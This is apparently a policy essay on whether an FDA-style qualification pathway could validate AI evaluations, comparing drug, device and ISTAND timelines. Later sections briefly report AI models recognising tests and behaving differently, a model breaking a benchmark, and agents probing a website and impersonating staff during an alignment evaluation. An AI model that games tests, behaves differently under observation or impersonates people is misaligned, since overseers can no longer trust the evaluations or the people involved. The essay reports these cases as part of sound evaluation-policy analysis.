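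The most useful idea from Japan is to involve regulators while researchers are still designing their work, whereas the FDA normally forms its review team after the letter of intent arrives. Uchijima and Kano suggest combining grants with qualification, and note that in fiscal 2021 the FDA began offering grants for tools whose letters of intent it had accepted.

### Is ISTAND quicker?

ISTAND, the FDA's qualification program for other kinds of tools, should be the best comparison for judging whether biomarkers and questionnaires are unusually slow to qualify, because it operates under the same law, with the same stages and review targets. The FDA made it permanent in July 2025 after a pilot. It had received 97 submissions by April 2026, 62 of them for new alternatives to existing methods, such as human cells on a chip instead of laboratory animals.

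Reasner and colleagues report that 66 of the 97 were letters of intent and that the FDA had accepted 18 of them. Requestors had also submitted two full packages and seven qualification plans, and the FDA had accepted three of the plans. The FDA had not qualified any ISTAND tool by the end of July 2026.

The FDA says that its average time to decide on an ISTAND letter fell by more than half in 2025, and credits its growing experience with the technology. This is encouraging, especially in a year of layoffs. But the FDA has not published the starting figure, so the average may still exceed the three-month target. If it was 12 months, for example, halving it would leave six. The letter is also the shortest stage. Biomarker letters took a median of only six months to review, so even an instant decision would barely shorten a project.

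ISTAND is also growing quickly. Its new projects will soon need reviews of their plans and evidence, which take much more expert time than reviews of letters of intent, so the program could lose its early speed.

### The device center and the KCCQ

The FDA's center for medical devices has its own program, Medical Device Development Tools. The center published a document describing the process in August 2017 and replaced it with the nonbinding *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023). Anyone can apply, and the FDA charges no fee. The process has two phases, a proposal and then the evidence, so a developer waits for one fewer decision than on the drug side. The center publishes a summary of the evidence for each qualified tool, including the tool's limitations.

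In *FDA Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, the consultant Chen (2026) counts 21 tools qualified by July 2026, more than the 13 biomarkers and COAs that the drug program qualified after the Cures Act. Chen also gives section 507 as the MDDT program's legal basis, which is probably a mistake because that section covers drug development tools.

However, some of the device tools involve much easier questions. *First FDA-Developed Medical Device Development Tool Receives Qualification* (Mulero, 2019) describes an FDA-made material that imitates human tissue, which companies can use to test the safety of ultrasound treatment devices before trying them on people. Researchers can check how it responds to ultrasound in a laboratory, without following patients for years. Other device tools are more like those in the drug program. For example, the center qualified WOUND-Q, a questionnaire for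 people with chronic wounds, in November 2024.

The two programs can be compared more directly on the KCCQ, the heart failure questionnaire, because both qualified it. The device center qualified it as a possible primary or secondary endpoint, but the drug program qualified it only for exploratory use. A device company could therefore plan to judge its product mainly on the questionnaire, with an assurance that a drug company studying similar patients didn't have.

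The legal standards explain some of this. A drug company has to provide "substantial evidence" that its product works, while a device company has to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Drug and device reviewers may also worry about different errors. If a drug lowers blood pressure in the lungs but shortens life, a symptom questionnaire could make it look good, and far more people might take the drug than would ever receive an implant. Each center's decision also applies only to its own kind of product, so the device center's decision did not bind the drug center.

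But the law is only part of the explanation, because the drug center's reviewers had already accepted the KCCQ as a secondary endpoint for several drugs. The drug program spent more than four years reaching a conclusion weaker than the agency's own practice, so a faster decision would have given drug companies very little.

The KCCQ's drug status has not changed since, even though later drugs relied on the questionnaire. The FDA's guidance lets the original requestor submit a new plan to modify a qualified tool, but Yang and colleagues found no clear process for moving a questionnaire from exploratory use to a primary or secondary endpoint. The developers of the Duchenne walking measure used such a process in Europe.

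## How quickly could a similar pathway qualify AI evaluations?

A pathway that ran like the FDA's would probably take more than five years to qualify an AI evaluation, meaning a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. It could take a little over two years if every review finished on time and the requestor had most of its evidence at the start. AI can change a lot in that time. Between January 2025 and mid-2026, the cost of having an AI system reach a particular score on one science exam fell by a factor of 725.

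### What qualification would mean for AI

Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations in major decisions about releasing AI models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many are benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. Qualification would add a public decision about the test itself.

A university that has written 200 hacking tasks might ask a public body to qualify them as a test of whether a language model could break into a company's network without expert help. Once the body agreed, any developer could use the test for that purpose, and officials would not have to reconsider it for each new model.

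The university could claim only that the score measures hacking skill accurately and that another laboratory would get the same result. It could instead make the more ambitious claim that a model scoring below some cut-off is safe to release. The score would then be a kind of surrogate endpoint, standing in for real attacks as bone density stands in for fractures.

### Who has proposed something like this

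Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for qualifying AI evaluations the way the FDA qualifies biomarkers. People who cite the FDA as a model for AI usually mean product approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), for example, responded to calls for regulators to examine AI systems before they reach the market.

The closest proposal concerns Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of early access to any model above a secret threshold.

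The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

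This resembles qualification because independent experts would examine the benchmarks as well as the model. But the benchmarks would presumably stay classified, so a developer could not read the evidence or plan around the decision, whereas a drug company can do both.

Other proposals cover parts of a qualification process. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* would have a new Commerce Department laboratory develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, which is closer to developing biomarkers than to qualifying them. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes a repository to support the EU's AI Act. It would indicate which benchmarks suit which tasks and categories of high-risk system. This resembles a context of use, but the repository would offer shared advice rather than a formal decision.

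Private groups have already started checking benchmarks, though regulators have no duty to accept their verdicts. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a program to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes an audit of medical benchmarks against six criteria, including how the benchmark's creators established the right answers, whether others may use the material, and whether the benchmark adds anything to the existing collection. Promising candidates then go on to independent reproduction.

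### What public bodies do now

Most government work on AI testing evaluates models rather than the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of this work in the United States. NIST lists recent CAISI assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that anyone can download. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026).

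For the tests themselves, NIST mainly offers guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST asked for comments by the end of March on a draft guide and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge." NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announces a companion report on the statistics of benchmark results. By February, an international network of government AI institutes had reached only a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations (NIST, 2026).

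A formal standard is further off. NIST (2025) plans to revise a draft standard on AI testing in several rounds and then hand it to a private standards organization, which could develop it into a voluntary standard.

The White House moved much faster than the FDA. The American Bazaar reports that agencies had 60 days to create the classified benchmarking process, less than the three months the FDA allows itself to review one letter of intent. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would use it. The government had still not published the framework on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

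A government can produce a testing framework in two months, but outsiders cannot tell whether its tests measure what they should. Qualification is supposed to answer that question, which is why it takes so long.

### An estimate from the FDA's record

The table below adds up the FDA's targets and recorded times under five sets of assumptions. The last column gives the date an evaluation would qualify if its letter of intent had arrived on January 31, 2025.

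| Assumptions | Reviews (months) | Requestor's work (months) | Total (months) | Date of qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review targets alone | 19 | 0 | 19 | August 2026 |
| Reviews on target, well-prepared requestor | 19 | 6 to 12 | 25 to 31 | February to August 2027 |
| Reviews on target, usual time to develop the plan | 19 | 32 | 51 | April 2029 |
| Recorded times, with no time to prepare the full package | 30 to 40 | 32 | 62 to 72 | March 2030 to January 2031 |
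| Recorded times, plus 12 to 42 months to prepare the full package | 30 to 40 | 44 to 74 | 74 to 114 | March 2031 to July 2034 |

The recorded review times are 6 to 13.4 months for the letter of intent, 11.9 to 14 months for the qualification plan and 12.5 months for the full package. Biomarker requestors took a median of 32 months to submit a plan. Nobody has measured the time to prepare a full package across many projects, so the last row uses two cases, bone density (about a year) and GLDH (three and a half years).

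The lower and upper ends of the recorded times combine figures from different periods. The time before package preparation is about 70 months using only the letter and plan reviews from after the 2020 guidance, or about 65 months using the figures for all projects.

Adding the median times for each stage also doesn't reliably give the median total time. Suppose three projects each have two stages, which take 1 and 10 months in the first project, 2 and 2 in the second, and 10 and 1 in the third. The median for each stage is 2 months, so the medians add up to 4. But the projects take 11, 4 and 11 months in total, so the median total is 11. With other numbers, the sum could be too high.

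The sums also mix two kinds of tool. The letter and plan figures are medians for biomarkers, while the 12.5 months is an average of five COA reviews, timed from a later starting point. For biomarkers, the FDA took 23 months to review the GLDH package and 28 months to review the one for bone density. Replacing the 12.5 months with those times would add 11 to 16 months to the last two rows.

Even so, the totals are similar to the times taken by the few projects that finished. AIM-NASH, the AI tool the FDA qualified for scoring liver biopsies, took 67 months. The six COAs with known durations averaged 74 months, and bone density took 116.

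Most projects never got that far, which is the biggest reason to think the estimates are too short. Including requestors that have yet to submit a plan would probably raise the 32-month estimate to at least 48 months, and the 62-to-72-month estimate to at least 78 to 88 months. By the end of 2025, the FDA had qualified fewer than one in five of the biomarker projects it had accepted. The table therefore describes a project that succeeds, and a requestor starting today has a good chance of never reaching qualification.

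The estimate of 25 to 31 months is the most interesting figure for AI but also the least certain, because it assumes 6 to 12 months of preparation. That assumption has some support, since PathAI drafted its plan for AIM-NASH in three months. But the estimate also assumes that reviewers accept every submission at the first attempt and declare it reviewable immediately. For COAs, the three reviewability assessments alone averaged about three and a half months. PathAI was about as well prepared as a requestor can be, and it still needed more than twice the 31 months.

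### How much AI changes in that time

Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games fell by 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

Their clearest example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. On January 31, 2025, OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. An evaluation submitted on the day of the o3 release would still have been under review at that point, even if the reviewers had met every FDA target and the requestor had taken no time.

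At a constant 13-fold yearly decline, the cost after T months falls by a factor of

13^(T ÷ 12)

which is about 210 after 25 months. The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from 3.23-fold per year on AIME 2024, a math competition, to 24.5-fold on another math benchmark, MATH 500. Those rates would cut the cost by a factor of 12 or 780 over the same 25 months. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows from 75-fold per year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Nobody should project any of these rates over the five or six years in the lower rows of the table.

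Lower costs can change what a test result means. Few criminals will make a hundred attempts at a cyberattack if each one costs $1,000 in computing, but many could if each costs $5. A test qualified on the assumption that attackers get one try could therefore become misleading even if the model's score stays the same. Still, prices are only indirect evidence that evaluations go out of date, because a test of chemistry knowledge measures the same thing however little it costs to run.

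Saturation is more direct evidence. A benchmark is saturated when many models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. For example, suppose one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and another solves 99. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.97 × 0.03 + 0.99 × 0.01) ÷ 100] ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. The test can't show which model is better, however good it was when both scored around 50%.

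This has happened to evaluations that matter for safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks from its own AI. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the second of these reports, the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research had saturated. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

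The benefit of qualifying a test depends on how long it stays informative:

useful life = time until the test goes out of date − time to qualify it

If a test lasts three years, a pathway that takes 25 to 31 months leaves 5 to 11 months to use it after qualification. A 51-month pathway would qualify it 15 months after it stopped working. *Lost in Vagueness* warns that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, in which case even the 19 months set by the targets would be too long.

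One remedy would be to qualify a method for writing and scoring tasks and let the owner replace the tasks as models improve. The FDA does something similar when it qualifies a biomarker without tying it to one laboratory test. The owner would have to show that each new set of tasks measured the same skill as the old one, but that should take much less time than repeating the whole qualification.

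### Why AI evaluations could be quicker

The best reason for optimism is that AI evaluations don't require patient follow-up. Trials using the qualified bone density measure need 24 months of it, and the osteoarthritis study tracked knees for 48. A developer can rerun many AI evaluations in days, so a requestor that finds a flaw in its first design can correct it and repeat the test the same month.

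A body that qualified AI evaluations could also repeat the work itself, by running the test on models it had access to and comparing the scores. The FDA cannot rerun a 16,000-person fracture trial, so it has to go through the records and send questions. Rerunning an AI evaluation might replace several rounds of questions about whether a result is reliable, and it would get cheaper each year.

AI can do some of the checking too. *InclusionMed* uses a language model with a fixed set of instructions to review benchmarks from their documentation. The audit also excludes benchmarks generated entirely by AI, which is sensible because a model that wrote the questions might share weaknesses with the model that answers them.

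These advantages might be enough to beat the 25 months for the modest claim that a test measures a skill accurately. If a requestor with 6 to 12 months of preparation could skip the first two stages and submit finished evidence once, as Europe allows, a 10-month review would bring the total to 16 to 22 months. As in Europe, the requestor would risk learning only at the end that it had run the wrong study, but that mistake is much less serious when the study takes weeks.

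### The missing outcome

The ambitious claim, that a low score means a model is safe, is much harder to support. The bone density researchers could compare changes in density with fractures in 21 trials. To validate a hacking test the same way, researchers would need test scores and data on real attacks for a similar number of models, because each model would count as one data point.

The bone density team's method may not work for tests that predict the worst outcomes. The team judged its surrogate by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the surrogate explains. Suppose 20 models have taken a test meant to predict whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and none has caused one. The outcomes don't vary, so R² is undefined, and we can't tell from the data whether the test is excellent or useless.

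Researchers can sometimes use a large number of trial runs instead. If a model completes n independent tasks without causing harm, then with 95% confidence its chance of causing harm on each task is below roughly

3 ÷ n

Showing that the chance of failure is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs without a failure. No medical researcher could follow that many patients for one measurement, but that many runs might be possible on a computer.

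The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A clotting protein doesn't change because a laboratory is measuring it, but AI models are increasingly likely to identify a task as a test and behave differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations, which more runs would not solve: the company's models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.

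Models can also defeat a test in ways its designers did not foresee. Stewart reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break an Epoch AI benchmark based on a board game. In October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff during another organization's alignment evaluation, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The incident exposed no private data, but it suggests that a qualifying body would have to approve a test's computer environment as well as its questions.

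Less extreme outcomes are easier to study. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its combined index of benchmark results. A high score did not guarantee acceptable work, though the test covered one workplace and used one pass mark, so the index may still rank models in the right order. A requestor would need to make many such comparisons between benchmark scores and real work.

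### Who holds the evidence

The bone density team spent about five years collecting old trial data from drug companies. Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI models belongs to a handful of competing developers, and it is about products they still sell or have not yet released.

Work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how this limits outside reviewers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing.

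METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." A qualifying body would find such evidence hard to use. It supports a judgment about the models of July 2026, but the main reason for that judgment weakens as models become more capable. It also provides little information about whether the underlying tests would detect a dangerous model.

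METR got much more access for its next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but qualification works only if outsiders can see why the regulator trusts a tool.

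Even with good access, experts can read the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. If a body had qualified a test for whether a model had crossed the old threshold, the test's context of use would have been out of date within months.

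Qualification would need data from several developers, because a test that works on one company's models might fail on another's. METR covered more than one company in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It also called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. A qualifying body could not avoid such comparisons, so it would probably need a legal right to the data.

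Developers can train a model on published test questions, whereas patients can read a fatigue questionnaire in advance without spoiling it. NIST says its new AI Technology Evaluation program therefore tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment. A qualifying body could also keep the tasks secret and publish the methods and results. It would then have to run the test itself or license trusted laboratories to do so, which could create a new queue.

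### Which delays could a new body avoid?

The FDA's lack of dedicated funding and binding deadlines would be the easiest problems to avoid. A new body could have its own budget and a legal duty to decide within a fixed time of submission. Reducing the recorded review times to the FDA's targets would save 11 to 21 months, but the process would still take 51 months if requestors took the usual 32 months to develop a plan.

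The money would have to pay for staff who work almost entirely on qualification. The FDA's qualification reviews get lower priority because the same experts have deadlines on drug applications. CAISI could easily repeat this mistake if it gave qualification to the staff who test models before release. A company waiting to launch a model would want its results within weeks, so the staff would test that model before reviewing a university's benchmark.

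Good reviewers would be scarce because AI companies want to hire the same people. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a federally funded research center could compete for them better than an ordinary government office. Such a center might help, but higher salaries would not increase the number of experts, and people who recently worked for a developer may have to recuse themselves from decisions about its tests.

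A new body could also split the decision in two. Friends of Cancer Research (2026) favors approving a biomarker's measurement method separately from the evidence that the biomarker is useful in a particular disease. The case for this is stronger in AI than in medicine. Reviewers might confirm within months that a hacking test measures a model's skill accurately, but evidence that a low score means the model is safe might never arrive. Developers could use the test in the meantime, as long as nobody mistook approval of the measurement for approval of the safety claim.

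Qualifications could expire automatically. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at release. Qualified evaluations could also be reassessed periodically, with a yearly check that they still separate safe models from dangerous ones. Renewal would have to be quick, because if a qualification lasted 12 months and each renewal took 10, the owner would spend 10 months of every year reapplying.

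Even with better management, developing the evidence would cause delays. Requestors would still propose vague uses, and a test of "whether a model is dangerous" would need as much narrowing as a biomarker for every disease. Some tests would measure very little, and the qualifying body would be right to refuse them. Somebody would also have to pay for work that every competitor could use for free.

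Demand for qualified tools could be even weaker in AI. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its product, so a measure the agency already accepts can save it time and money. The White House framework for AI models is voluntary, and a developer can release a model based on its own tests. The developer has little reason to spend two years qualifying an evaluation unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer will insist on the result.
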